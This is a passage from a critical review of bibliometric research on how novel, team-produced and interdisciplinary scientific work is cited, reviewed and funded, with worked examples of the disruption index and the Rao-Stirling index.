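### Recognition from other fields

Highly novel papers owed their long-run success to citations from other fields. Wang and colleagues separated citations by papers that shared a subject category with the original (the home field) from citations by papers that did not (foreign fields). After 15 years, highly novel papers had nearly twice the odds of being in the top 1% by foreign citations, but no clear advantage by home citations. For about the first seven years, they were at a disadvantage in their home field. Foreign citations take longer to arrive for all papers, which explains part of the overall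 delay, but novel papers were slow to win recognition in both home and foreign fields.

The researchers see the pattern as consistent with resistance from established paradigms. But a paper that cites journals from a distant field may often be about a topic that interests researchers in that field, so it could find readers there even if colleagues in its own field had no objection to it. The citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

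Novel papers also appeared in journals with lower impact factors than comparable papers. An impact factor is roughly the average number of citations that a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in the current year, so editors who want a high one have a reason to avoid work that is recognised slowly. Publication in weaker journals doesn't fully explain the delay, however, since novel papers were slow to gain citations even in journals in the top 10% of their field by impact factor. The estimates also imply that, outside those journals, highly novel papers had about 140% higher odds than other papers of being in the top 1% by citations after 15 years, compared with about 30% higher odds inside them. An employer who screens candidates by the prestige of their journals would therefore tend to miss the papers for which novelty made the most difference.

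### How reviewers rate novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) examined how experts judge ideas when deciding what to fund, before there is finished work to cite. The researchers ran a real grant competition at a US medical school for research on endocrine-related disease, which drew 150 short, single-author proposals. They recruited 142 accomplished medical scientists from inside and outside the disease area and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 ratings. Reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

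A librarian labelled the proposals with medical subject headings, as if they were published papers. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of headings that had never appeared together in the published literature. They measured a reviewer's distance from a proposal by comparing its headings with those on the reviewer's own papers.

Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. After controlling for each proposal and reviewer, scores were 0.86 points higher for the most distant match than for the closest. Because reviewers were assigned at random, this is good evidence that closeness itself lowered the scores. Boudreau and colleagues think that reviewers notice more flaws in proposals close to their expertise. Ranking proposals by the scores of their closest experts, instead of all their reviewers, moved the average proposal by about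 32 places out of 150.

An interview panel could have the same problem if one candidate faces an expert in their exact topic and another doesn't. But the result may not carry over when reviewers know who the applicants are. Reviewers do know this on grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health, and an earlier study by Li found that those committees favoured applicants who had cited committee members.

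Novelty was also associated with lower scores. After adjustment, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points below the least novel. But scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

This second finding is much weaker than the first. The researchers could randomise reviewers but not novelty, so novel proposals may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. The estimate uses only 689 ratings, or roughly 49 proposals at about 14 ratings each. The unadjusted correlation between novelty and score was −0.03, so the large penalty appears only after adjusting for topic, the author's record and features of the proposal. The researchers argue that these controls leave little room for other explanations, but a model with many controls and so few proposals can give unstable estimates.

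### Bias or a fair price for risk

If novel projects fail more often, reviewers may have been right to mark them down. Boudreau and colleagues instead argue that experts misread unfamiliar ideas because they judge them with mental models built for familiar ones. They point out that reviewers did not disagree more about novel proposals, although one might expect more disagreement if reviewers were simply less certain about them. But reviewers could all agree that an idea is risky and give it the same low score. The researchers acknowledge that novelty may go with lower expected results, and they have no record of what the proposals would have achieved.

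To use the citation evidence, we need to know how often novel projects fail. Suppose that 70% of conventional projects lead to a paper, and that papers from novel projects receive 16% more citations, as the highly novel papers did. Novel projects would then match conventional ones in average citations per project if about 60% of them led to a paper. If their papers also had 57% higher odds of reaching the top 1%, a success rate of about 45% would be enough to produce as many top-1% papers. At 50%, novel projects would produce fewer citations on average but more top-1% papers, so a reviewer would be right to mark them down only if the goal were average citations rather than breakthroughs.

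If reviewers resist novelty to protect their own field's paradigm, those whose own work was closest to the proposals should have been harshest on the novel ones. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiment, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out. Whatever its cause, the novelty penalty appeared across reviewers, so averaging more opinions would not remove it.

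### Whether the kind of novelty matters

The scores so far measure novelty only by how papers combine sources. *What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?* (Leahey, Lee and Funk, 2023) instead distinguishes new methods, new theories and new results. It uses scientists' essays about their own "Citation Classics", papers with unusually many citations, to compare the type of novelty with how disruptive each paper was. New methods tended to be more disruptive and new theories less so, while new results had no robust effect. Methods may be more disruptive because scientists can use them without knowing or citing the earlier work behind them, whereas a theory often draws attention back to the ideas it develops. Since all the papers were already highly cited, the study can't show which type of novelty is most likely to succeed.

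Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty*, applied the same three types to 15,322 articles published in *Nature Communications* between 2016 and 2021. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to identify the novelty claims in each introduction. About 61% of papers claimed only new results and 37% claimed all three types. The papers that claimed only new results received about 19% more citations over five years, and their odds of being in the top 1% were 43% higher.

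This seems to conflict with the long-run advantage that Wang and colleagues found for novel papers, but five years may be too short a window. Moderately novel papers in their study took nine years to pull clearly ahead. The classification is also doubtful. Only 41 papers were labelled as combining new methods and new results without a new theory, and none as claiming a new theory alone, so the model may have tended to label papers as having either all three types or only new results. The researchers checked its labels on only 50 papers. They also measured what authors claimed was new, which may differ from what was new.

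To find new ideas, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025), in *Beyond Citations*, searched the titles and abstracts of 75 million papers for words, phrases and combinations of these that had never appeared before. "Polymerase chain reaction", for example, first appeared in a 1986 paper by Kary Mullis, who later won a Nobel Prize for the method. About 25% of papers introduced a new phrase, but later papers made little use of most of these phrases.

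These scores had low correlations with those based on references, so the two approaches largely identify different papers as novel. To compare them, Arts and colleagues matched 584 papers linked to Nobel Prizes with ordinary papers from the same journal, year and subfield. The number of new phrases was the measure of novelty at publication that best distinguished the two groups. After adjustment, neither the atypicality score of Uzzi and colleagues nor the first-time-pair score of Wang and colleagues distinguished them. Veugelers, who co-authored the study with Arts, had also helped create the first-time-pair score.

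The test favours text-based scores, because successful ideas tend to acquire lasting names. Text-based scores also miss some discoveries, including the Nobel-winning work on how cells use the protein ubiquitin to mark other proteins for destruction. Still, the reference-based scores could not pick out papers that experts regard as breakthroughs, which is a serious problem. Under both approaches, novel papers tend to collect more citations in the long run. But the two approaches select different papers, so the extra risk and slow recognition of papers with new journal pairs may not apply to papers that introduce new phrases.

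The text data also suggest that even a long citation window undercounts the influence of new ideas. Papers that reused a new word were about 53 times as likely as matched papers to cite the work that introduced it, but only a small minority cited it, and that share fell as the idea aged. Scientists tended to cite more recent work instead, so some of the credit for a new idea goes to the people who develop it later.

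## Team size and disruption

Employers decide how many people to put on a project as well as whom to hire. The best-known study of team size, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), found that small teams' work was more likely to replace earlier ideas, while large teams' work was more likely to build on them. Later re-analyses have found effects in both directions, most of them very small. The disagreement is largely about how the disruption index works.

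### How the index works

Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the index in 2017 to study patents, and Wu and colleagues adapted it to papers, as *In search of innovative potential* explains. To score a paper, researchers sort later papers into three groups:

- F: papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references
- B: papers that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references
- R: papers that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper

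The score is then

DI = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper scores 1 if later papers cite it and none cite its sources, and −1 if every later paper that cites it or its sources cites both. R, the number of later papers that cite only the sources, cannot change the sign of the score, but a large R pulls it towards zero.

Suppose that 80 later papers cite a certain paper. The table shows its score with a short reference list and with a longer one.

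| Reference list | F | B | R | DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 20 | 120 | 40 / 200 = 0.20 |
| Longer | 45 | 35 | 220 | 10 / 300 = 0.03 |

Both rows describe the same research, cited by the same 80 papers. But 15 of those papers also cite one of the added references, so they move from F to B, and another 100 papers cite an added reference but not the focal paper. The score falls from 0.20 to 0.03 because the reference list covers earlier work more thoroughly.

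A single popular reference can have a similar effect. If the first version had also cited a standard statistical method that 3,800 other papers cite, R would rise to 3,920 and the score would drop to 0.01, even if F and B stayed the same.

To reduce the noise from perfunctory citations, one variant, DI5, counts a paper in B only if it cites at least five of the focal paper's references. Another leaves R out of the formula. Whether a paper looks disruptive can also depend on the citation window researchers choose.

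### The original finding

Wu and colleagues analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. A 2017 preprint of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, covered over 50 million works and describes the methods in detail. Citations rose modestly with team size, but disruption fell with each added member. From teams of one to teams of fifty, the average disruption percentile fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption.

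Lin, Yin and colleagues reproduced the raw pattern in 48.6 million publications when they checked the scores in their SciSciNet database. They did not adjust for other differences between small and large teams.

A paper with a low disruption score can still be important. Wu and colleagues compare a paper by Bak and others on self-organised criticality, a theory in physics, with one by Davis and others that produced a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had already predicted. The two received similar numbers of citations. Most papers that cited Bak's did not cite its references, whereas those that cited the condensate paper nearly always cited its predecessors too, so it counts as developing earlier work. Wolfgang Ketterle received a share of the 2001 Nobel Prize for that work. An organisation that wants breakthroughs would presumably be happy with either paper.

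Inventive people may prefer small teams, which could explain the link between team size and disruption. Wu and colleagues tested this on the papers of 88,863 scientists with Google Scholar profiles, using author fixed effects to compare each scientist's papers only with that scientist's other papers. Without the fixed effects, each added team member went with a fall of 0.00027 in the disruption index. With them, the fall was 0.00018, about two thirds as large. Also adjusting for topic, based on titles and abstracts, reduced it to 0.00017.

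This is good evidence that stable differences between people don't explain the whole pattern. It does not show that a smaller team would make a given project more disruptive, because the same person may choose larger teams for some kinds of work than for others. A doctor might write theoretical papers alone and run clinical trials with twenty colleagues. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of topic may miss such differences.

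The coefficients are also tiny. Ten extra team members would lower a paper's disruption score by 0.0018 on a scale from −1 to 1, according to the within-author estimate. The decline looks much steeper in percentiles because most papers score close to zero, so a small change in score moves a paper past many others.

### Why small teams might disrupt

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to small teams looking further into the past. Papers by small teams cited older and less popular work, while larger teams built on recent successes. Small teams' papers also took longer to be recognized. On an index of delayed attention, papers by one or two authors scored four times as high on average as papers by ten. The researchers suggest that small teams have more to gain and less to lose from a risky idea, while large teams need steady funding and a steady reputation. *Small Teams Disrupt*, Lingfei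 Wu's account of the project, adds that large teams may interfere with the insights of individual members.

The data show what teams cited but do not test these motives. Some of the association between popular sources and low disruption also simply follows from the formula, whatever the quality of the ideas. Many papers cite a popular source without citing the focal paper, which adds a lot to R and pulls a positive score towards zero.

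A less famous result suggests that funding small teams may not produce more disruptive research. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be conservative, that applicants may write cautious proposals to please them, or that a funded team may feel bound to its plan. If these explanations are right, a small team working to a detailed grant proposal may lose whatever advantage it had.

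The decline appeared in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computer and information technology, where researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings, and the data did not include those papers. Most AI research belongs to this group, so the finding is least reliable in the field where an AI safety organisation would want to apply it.

### Long reference lists and missing ones

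Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts*, argue that the index falls as reference lists grow, whether or not science becomes less innovative. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams grew over the same period, and larger teams tend to write papers with longer reference lists. A study that doesn't control for reference counts could therefore attribute a fall in the index to team size when longer lists caused it. The same three researchers had made this argument in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023).

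Their example compares two papers that other researchers had used to illustrate the index. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017. The first had two authors and six references, and the second had more than 200 authors and 452 references. Part of the gap may reflect real differences between the discoveries, but the scores can't show how much.

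Petersen and colleagues tested the effect of reference-list length using a change at the journal *PNAS*, which began offering a longer, online-only format in 2011. Format did not affect how the journal reviewed or prioritised papers. The longer papers averaged 57 references and the others 41, but the two groups were similar in team size and citations. Disruption scores for the longer papers were closer to zero, and the difference in reference counts accounted for the whole gap. Authors chose their own format, so this isn't a randomised experiment, but it supports the claim that longer reference lists move scores closer to zero.

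Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for publication year, reference count and citation count. They scored each paper relative to others from the same journal and year. With these controls, disruption rose slightly with team size instead of falling. The difference between papers with 2 authors and papers with 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which the researchers describe as noise. They did not compare the same authors' work in teams of different sizes, so they could not rule out that differences between the people who join large and small teams affected the result.

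Missing data cause a related problem. If a database has lost a paper's references, B and R are both zero and the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Petersen and colleagues report that Holst and colleagues found many such records among older publications, and that removing them largely eliminated a widely reported decline in disruption over time. Holst and colleagues make a weaker claim in the title of their 2026 publication, that these artefacts "can partially drive" the decline.

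Holst and colleagues studied trends over time, but missing references could also affect comparisons between team sizes. Solo papers were more common in earlier decades, when records were worse. If solo papers are missing references more often, some of their apparent disruptiveness comes from gaps in the database. Petersen and colleagues guarded against this by excluding papers with fewer than ten references.

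### Whether five years is too short

Lin, Li and Wu (2025) respond to this criticism in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, pointing out that Petersen and colleagues counted citations for only five years after publication. If small teams' work takes longer to be recognized, a five-year window will underestimate how disruptive that work is.

They reproduced the small positive effect using Petersen and colleagues' model, with controls for references and citations, and then varied the citation window from 1 to 25 years. The slope turned negative at about ten years. Because their data ended in 2020, the longer windows required older papers, so the change could have come from either the window or the age of the papers. They therefore repeated the comparison on 676,831 papers, all from 2005, and got nearly the same result. They describe the longer window in this check as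 twenty years, although citations up to 2020 would allow only fifteen.

The argument is plausible and fits the slow recognition of novel papers described in the previous section. But in two later studies that varied the citation window, lengthening it did not turn a positive slope negative. In the first, longer windows moved the average estimate very slightly towards positive. In the second, the direction of the slope depended on how the researchers handled reference lists and was the same at every window from 2 to 30 years. A short window may hide some small-team successes, but it does not seem to explain the whole disagreement.

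### Running every reasonable model

In the first of these studies, *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) ran models with all 320 combinations of the choices on which the two sides differed, along with several versions of the index. They used 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, and to avoid missing references they kept only papers whose entire reference lists were in the database.

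On these data, disruption fell by 0.024 standard deviations for each added author in a model like that of Wu and colleagues, but rose by 0.006 in one like that of Petersen and colleagues. The choice of model alone was enough to reverse the result. Of the 320 models, 222 gave a statistically significant negative effect and 38 a significant positive one.

The table shows how much each choice moved the estimate on average. For comparison, the average estimate across the 320 models was −0.0069.

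| Choice | Average change in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Comparing authors with themselves | −0.0075 |
| Adjusting for citation count | +0.0049 |
| Adjusting for reference count | +0.0013 |
| Excluding papers with extremely many citations or references | +0.0007 |
| Using DI5 instead of the original index | +0.0077 |
| Counting citations up to 2023 instead of for five years | +0.0017 |

In this sample, the measured relationship between team size and disruption depended more on how researchers defined the disruption index and whether they compared papers by the same author than on reference counts or citation windows. The public debate had been mostly about citation inflation and citation windows.

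Leibel and Bornmann then narrowed the set to 60 models they considered defensible. All 60 compare authors with themselves, adjust for citation counts and use a window of at least ten years. Fifty-eight gave a significant negative effect, and none gave a significant positive one. The average effect was −0.0091 standard deviations per added author, and the estimates ranged from about zero to −0.0154.

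That is consistent with Wu and colleagues' claim about direction, but the effect is very small. The average estimate implies that papers by two authors and papers by seven differ by about 5% of a standard deviation, and even the largest estimate implies only 8%. In this sample, 5% of a standard deviation is about 0.0007 points on the original index. That is roughly 0.0001 points per author, close to the 0.00018 that Wu and colleagues found within authors. The two studies therefore disagree much less about the size of the effect than the headline in *Nature* might suggest.

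The gap in disruption between authors at the 90th percentile and the median author was 30% of a standard deviation, about six times the gap between teams of two and seven. For an employer, this suggests that who does the work matters more than how many people do it. But the comparison probably exaggerates the differences between authors. The sample averages only about 3.3 papers per author, and with so few, some authors will have extreme averages by luck. An author who ranks in the top tenth on three papers would probably rank lower on the next three.

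The narrowing also involved judgement. Leibel and Bornmann adjust for citation counts in all 60 models because high citations don't indicate disruption. But citations arrive after publication and may depend on team size, so adjusting for them could distort the comparison. Reference counts raise a similar problem, because a team with a radical idea may cite few sources simply because few relevant ones exist. The researchers mention that Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper on the h-index, a measure of a researcher's output and citations, had only six references. Adjusting for reference counts removes part of a real effect if small teams have more ideas like this, but failing to adjust creates a false effect if they merely cite less thoroughly. The researchers could not decide between these possibilities and ran the models with and without the adjustment.

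Many papers also enter the regressions several times, once for each author, so the standard errors are too small and the 58 significant results are weaker evidence than they appear. About 81% of the papers are in biology or medicine, and very few are in engineering or computing. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that small and large teams contribute about equally to disruptive research, which seems the fairest reading of their results, at least for the fields they covered.

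### Balancing the reference lists

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, preprint, October 2026) argues that the small-team advantage is mostly an artefact. Huang and Xie analysed about 47 million papers from OpenAlex, an open database. Mean disruption fell steeply as reference lists grew to about 30 items, then levelled off near zero. To see how much of this decline was mechanical, they shuffled citations at random, which destroys any real information about disruption. About 85% of the decline remained.

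Solo papers more often had short reference lists, so the researchers then randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until every team size had the same distribution of list lengths as solo papers. When they recalculated the index, the slope reversed, and larger teams appeared more disruptive.

This shows how fragile the original result is, but it doesn't establish the opposite. Deleting references raises scores mechanically, and the procedure does this only to papers with two or more authors. A paper that has lost half its references also differs from one that always had a short list. An author who cites only 20 sources will probably choose the most relevant ones, which later papers are likely to cite too. A random 20 from a list of 40 will include more marginal sources, so fewer later papers will cite them together with the focal paper. The deletion could therefore overcorrect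 in favour of large teams. Huang and Xie acknowledge that it changes which sources remain, and they call the exercise a diagnostic, not a causal estimate.

Their supplement also complicates the claim that larger teams cite more. Among papers from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s with at least five references, solo papers had longer reference lists on average than papers from any other team-size group. Both findings can be true if many solo papers have very short lists and some have extremely long ones. The problem may then lie mainly with the short lists, which often belong to editorials and comments rather than research.

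### Scoring one reference at a time

Huang and Xie also propose a new index that does not automatically penalize papers for long reference lists. They score the focal paper against one reference at a time, using the same formula, and average the results. On this index, mean disruption rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers by ten or more authors. The increase appears in all four broad scientific domains and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

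They tested the one-reference index and the standard index on six sets of recognised breakthroughs, including work honoured by the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award in computer science and the Lasker Awards in medicine. They measured how often a randomly chosen breakthrough scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. With the one-reference index, the breakthrough scored higher 94% to 98% of the time on every set. With the standard index, the figure was 79% for the Turing Award and 73% for the Nobel Prize, but only 55% for papers that had won "test of time" awards at computer science conferences. The standard index did worse than chance on milestone papers in the *Physical Review* journals (40%) and on *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year (26%).

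This is a problem for everyone who uses the standard index to study breakthroughs, whatever relationship they find between team size and disruption. Some of the recognised papers may have developed earlier ideas, as the condensate paper did, and their low scores would then be correct. But disruption would then be a poor measure of the kind of success that most organisations want.

An example shows a different weakness in the new index. Suppose the index scores two papers on unrelated topics, each against one of its own sources. In both cases, 500 later papers cite the source but not the focal paper, and 20% of the papers that cite the focal paper also cite the source.

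- A heavily cited paper with 1,000 citations has F = 800 and B = 200, so it scores 600 / 1,500 = 0.40.
- A little-cited paper with 10 citations has F = 8 and B = 2, so it scores 6 / 510 = 0.01.

Later authors were equally likely to bypass the source in both cases, yet the first paper scores about 34 times as high. More generally, if C is the focal paper's citation count and b is the share of those citations that are joint, the score against one reference is

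(1 − 2b) × C / (C + R)

A paper with more citations gets a higher score as long as fewer than half of those citations are joint. The standard index contains the same factor, but it counts a citation as joint if the later paper also cites any of the original paper's references. Most citations of a well-known paper may be joint by this definition, and further citations then lower the score. When researchers look at one reference at a time, the joint share will usually be well below half, so more citations will usually raise the score.

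The one-reference index may therefore partly track citation counts. That could explain its success with prize-winning papers, which tend to be very highly cited. It could also explain some of the index's rise with team size, since larger teams' papers receive more citations. In Huang and Xie's data, 39% of solo papers had never been cited, compared with 14.5% of papers by ten or more authors. They excluded uncited papers from the main analysis, but the difference suggests how much attention varies with team size.

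A modest difference in citations can noticeably change a paper's disruption score. If a paper scores 0.19 against a source and a tenth of the papers citing it also cite that source, about 46% more citations would raise its score to 0.25, with everything else unchanged. Larger teams also cite more popular sources, which lowers the score, so the net effect of team size is uncertain.

The supplement shows that reference counts alone cannot identify the breakthroughs, but it contains no such test for citation counts and no comparison of small and large teams whose papers have equal numbers of citations. Until someone makes that comparison, the new index is weak evidence that larger teams are more disruptive.

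Huang and Xie also note that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same domain and decade. This comparison doesn't depend on any disruption index. But the database has fewer than 600 Nobel papers, so one physics paper with a few thousand authors could account for the whole difference, and a median would be more informative.

### Whether the structure of collaboration matters more

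In *Synergy, not size*, Zheng and Hou (2025) tried to capture how people work together, which team size does not measure. They calculated a "synergy factor" for 14.3 million papers in 19 disciplines and report that synergy accounts for 75 to 85% of the relationship between team composition and disruption. This would suggest that managers should attend to collaboration instead of headcount.

Zheng and Hou, however, do not measure collaboration directly. They infer the synergy factor from how common each team size is in a discipline, assuming that scientists tend to choose the sizes that work best. They then fit a smooth curve to the results and give each paper the curve's value for its team size. The estimated synergy peaks at about four authors in physics, about six in medicine and one in philosophy.

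Every five-person team in the same discipline therefore gets the same synergy score, however well its members work together. Since Zheng and Hou analyse each discipline separately, the score depends only on team size within each analysis, and it cannot show that synergy matters instead of size. At most, their result suggests that disruption doesn't change linearly with team size. Common team sizes may also reflect funding rules or equipment costs more than what works best.

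Zheng and Hou also report that papers with exceptional researchers have disruption scores 561% higher, but average scores are so close to zero that even an increase this large can be a tiny difference. Their more interesting claim is that papers by authors with a record of disruptive work tend to be more disruptive, while papers by highly cited authors tend to be less so. If this holds up, citation counts would be a poor way to choose people for disruptive projects. But the study used DI5 with a five-year window, so the finding is open to the same objections as other short-window results.

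### Patents and software

The re-analyses of team size all used scientific papers, and Huang and Xie limit their conclusion to publications. Nobody in this dispute has shown that the patent and software results are wrong, but those results rely on the same formula and have their own problems.

For patents, the result depends on whether researchers count citations made by applicants or by the examiners who review the applications. Wu and colleagues reasonably used applicants' citations, arguing that examiners tend to cite competing inventions rather than those the new one builds on. But in their comparison of the two for 2009, disruption fell with team size when they used applicants' citations and rose when they used examiners'.

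Lin, Li and Wu's defence of the result for papers does not easily extend to patents and software either. The patent analysis uses data from 2002 to 2014, so no patent had more than about twelve years to collect citations, and most had far fewer. The software data span only 2011 to 2014. If short windows hide the advantage of small teams, it is odd that the advantage showed up so clearly in software.

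The software result looks the weakest of the three. The data came from GitHub, where programmers can copy, or "fork", each other's projects. Wu and colleagues counted a project as citing another if one of its core members forked the other while working on it. The resulting network included only 26,900 of about 16 million projects, and 69% of the codebases scored exactly 1. A project gets that score if it has no recorded sources and somebody later forks it, which is the same artefact that Holst and colleagues found in papers. Larger teams also get longer lists of sources, because every core member's forks count as citations. Longer lists tend to lower the score, so disruption could fall with team size in these data even if large teams wrote equally original software.

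## How interdisciplinary work is cited, reviewed and funded

Crossing fields can bring new ideas and a wider audience, but it can also produce work that specialists in any single field don't know how to judge. *Beyond citation-based metrics* points out that some researchers have found that interdisciplinary papers receive more citations than others, while some have found no difference or a disadvantage. The result depends heavily on how researchers measure interdisciplinarity and how long they count citations. Most of the measured effects are small, including those in journal peer review.

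### Variety, balance and disparity

Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D’Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, call the number of fields in a reference list its variety, the evenness of the spread its balance and the distance between the fields its disparity. The Rao-Stirling index combines all three in one number:

RS = sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of different fields i and j

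Here pᵢ is the share of references in field i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between fields i and j on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers usually calculate this distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two fields' citation patterns. The sum includes each pair in both orders. Counting each pair once would halve every score without changing the ranking.

Suppose that two papers have 20 references each, of which 12 are to ecology. The first paper's other references are to evolutionary biology (5) and genetics (3), which are close to ecology. The second paper's are to economics (5) and philosophy (3), which are far from it. The shares are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 in both cases. With invented distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 for the near fields and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 for the far ones, the scores are:

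- Near fields: 2 × (0.60 × 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.2) = 0.13
- Far fields: 2 × (0.60 × 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.7) = 0.45

The table adds a third paper, which has 18 references to ecology and two to economics. Balance ranges from 0 to 1, and disparity is the average distance between the fields.

| Reference list | Variety | Balance | Disparity | Rao-Stirling |
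|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology 12, evolutionary biology 5, genetics 3 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ecology 12, economics 5, philosophy 3 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Ecology 18, economics 2 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The first and third papers have nearly the same Rao-Stirling score, although one blends three neighbouring fields and the other is an ecology paper with two references from distant fields. If these kinds of mixing affect citations differently, a study that uses only this combined score could miss both effects.

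### The three components over short and long windows

Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, therefore estimated separately how each component was related to citations. They studied 646,669 articles from 2001 and compared papers published in the same journal, adjusting for international collaboration and the numbers of authors, pages and references. The table shows how citations differed when one component was a standard deviation higher.

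| Component | Citations after 3 years | Citations after 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | −1.3% | +1.5% |
| Balance | No clear difference | −2.4% |
| Disparity | −2.4% | +5.8% |

Papers that cited many fields, or fields far apart, received slightly fewer citations than others at first but more in the long run. Papers that divided their references evenly among fields were cited about as often as others at first but less often later. Wang and colleagues connect this later shortfall with the advantage that Uzzi and colleagues found for papers with a conventional core, since evenly split papers lack such a core.

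The estimates above come from models that include one component at a time. When the researchers put all three in the same model, only disparity kept a clearly significant effect, in both the short and the long run. The evidence on variety and balance is therefore weaker than it appears in the table.

Wang and colleagues give two possible reasons why balanced papers do worse in the long run. Work that draws equally on several disciplines may fail more often, because it is hard to combine their ways of reasoning into something useful. Or scientists trained in one discipline may not recognise the value of such work. Either would lower citation counts, so the counts cannot be used to tell poor work from good work that readers overlook.

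Comparing papers within the same journal controls for many differences in topic and for journal prestige. But if interdisciplinary papers have trouble getting into good journals, the comparison also leaves out that part of their disadvantage.

The differences in three-year citations are far too small to matter when an employer looks at a candidate's publications. A paper that would otherwise have 20 citations would have about half a citation fewer for each standard deviation increase in disparity.

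### Near and distant fields

Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that papers combining more distant fields received fewer citations. They studied 62,408 articles from 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science, and atomic, molecular and chemical physics, counting citations over five years and adjusting for field. The Rao-Stirling index had no clear relationship with citations, but its components did. For a paper with average citations for its field, their estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in variety goes with roughly 17% more citations, while the same increase in balance goes with 9% fewer and in disparity with 5% fewer.

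The combined index hid these effects because some were positive and others negative. As each component increased, citations also rose up to a point and then fell (an inverted U). Most papers had less variety, but more balance and disparity, than the levels associated with the most citations. The researchers conclude that citing several nearby fields in small proportions, which they call proximal interdisciplinarity, helps a paper get cited. Papers that drew heavily on distant fields, which they call distal interdisciplinarity, received fewer citations.

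The estimate for variety may partly reflect longer reference lists, because variety had a correlation of 0.60 with the number of references and the main model did not adjust for that number. The direction of the results held in a check that separated papers with very short and very long lists.

Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, reached the opposite conclusion about distance. Using a map of science with 554 subdisciplines, they listed every pair of subdisciplines that each of 9.2 million papers cited. For each pair, they compared the citations of papers that drew on both subdisciplines with the average for all papers that drew on one of them, then sorted the pairs into ten groups by distance. Citation rates were 26% above this average in the closest group and 72% above it in the most distant.

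The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Larivière and colleagues scored pairs of subdisciplines rather than papers. A paper that cites two subdisciplines contributes one pair and one that cites ten contributes 45, so papers that cite many subdisciplines dominate the averages. Those papers also tend to receive more citations. Papers citing a single subdiscipline had citation rates 34% below average, and only papers citing at least five were above average. Papers that cite many subdisciplines probably also supply most of the distant pairs, so part of the apparent benefit of distance could come from the number of subdisciplines cited or from a long reference list.

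Another difference, noted by Yegros-Yegros and colleagues, is that Larivière and colleagues count a pair the same whether a paper has one reference to a distant field or ten. Many of their long-distance papers may therefore have only a small distant component, like the ecology paper with two economics references. Larivière and colleagues also did not adjust for collaboration. In Yegros-Yegros and colleagues' data, disparity had a very slight positive correlation with citations (0.019) before any adjustment and a negative association afterwards.

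A few extreme pairs also raised the averages. Across the four most distant groups, the average citation rate rose from 64% to 72% above expectation, but the median stayed at about 50%. Papers that cited research on both child abuse and leukaemia had the highest rate in the study, at 27.5 times the citations expected of papers that cite child abuse research. Fields differ greatly in how much they cite, so a paper from a field with few citations can exceed expectation simply by reaching readers in a field with many. The same combination can fall below expectation when it is compared with papers in the field with many citations.

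In computer science and electrical engineering, citation rates rose from 25% above expectation for the closest pairs to 146% above for the most distant, but the data cover these fields poorly.

The two papers that measured components probably differ partly because of timing. Wang and colleagues found that disparity had a negative effect after three years and a positive one after 13, while Yegros-Yegros and colleagues used a five-year window. But Yegros-Yegros and colleagues think a more important reason is that Wang and colleagues built their components statistically from several overlapping measures, so "disparity" doesn't mean exactly the same thing in both studies.

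### How much the measure matters

Even for the same papers, the relationship between interdisciplinarity and citations can depend on the measure used. Wang and colleagues tried seven common measures on their 2001 articles before they extracted the components. Citations over 13 years rose with the number of fields cited. They also rose by about 4% for each standard deviation increase in the Rao-Stirling index. But the share of references from outside a paper's own field had an inverted U-shaped relationship with citations, with a peak at about 40% based on the coefficients. Compared with a paper with no outside references, a paper at the peak would receive roughly 7% more citations, and one with only outside references would receive about 8% fewer.

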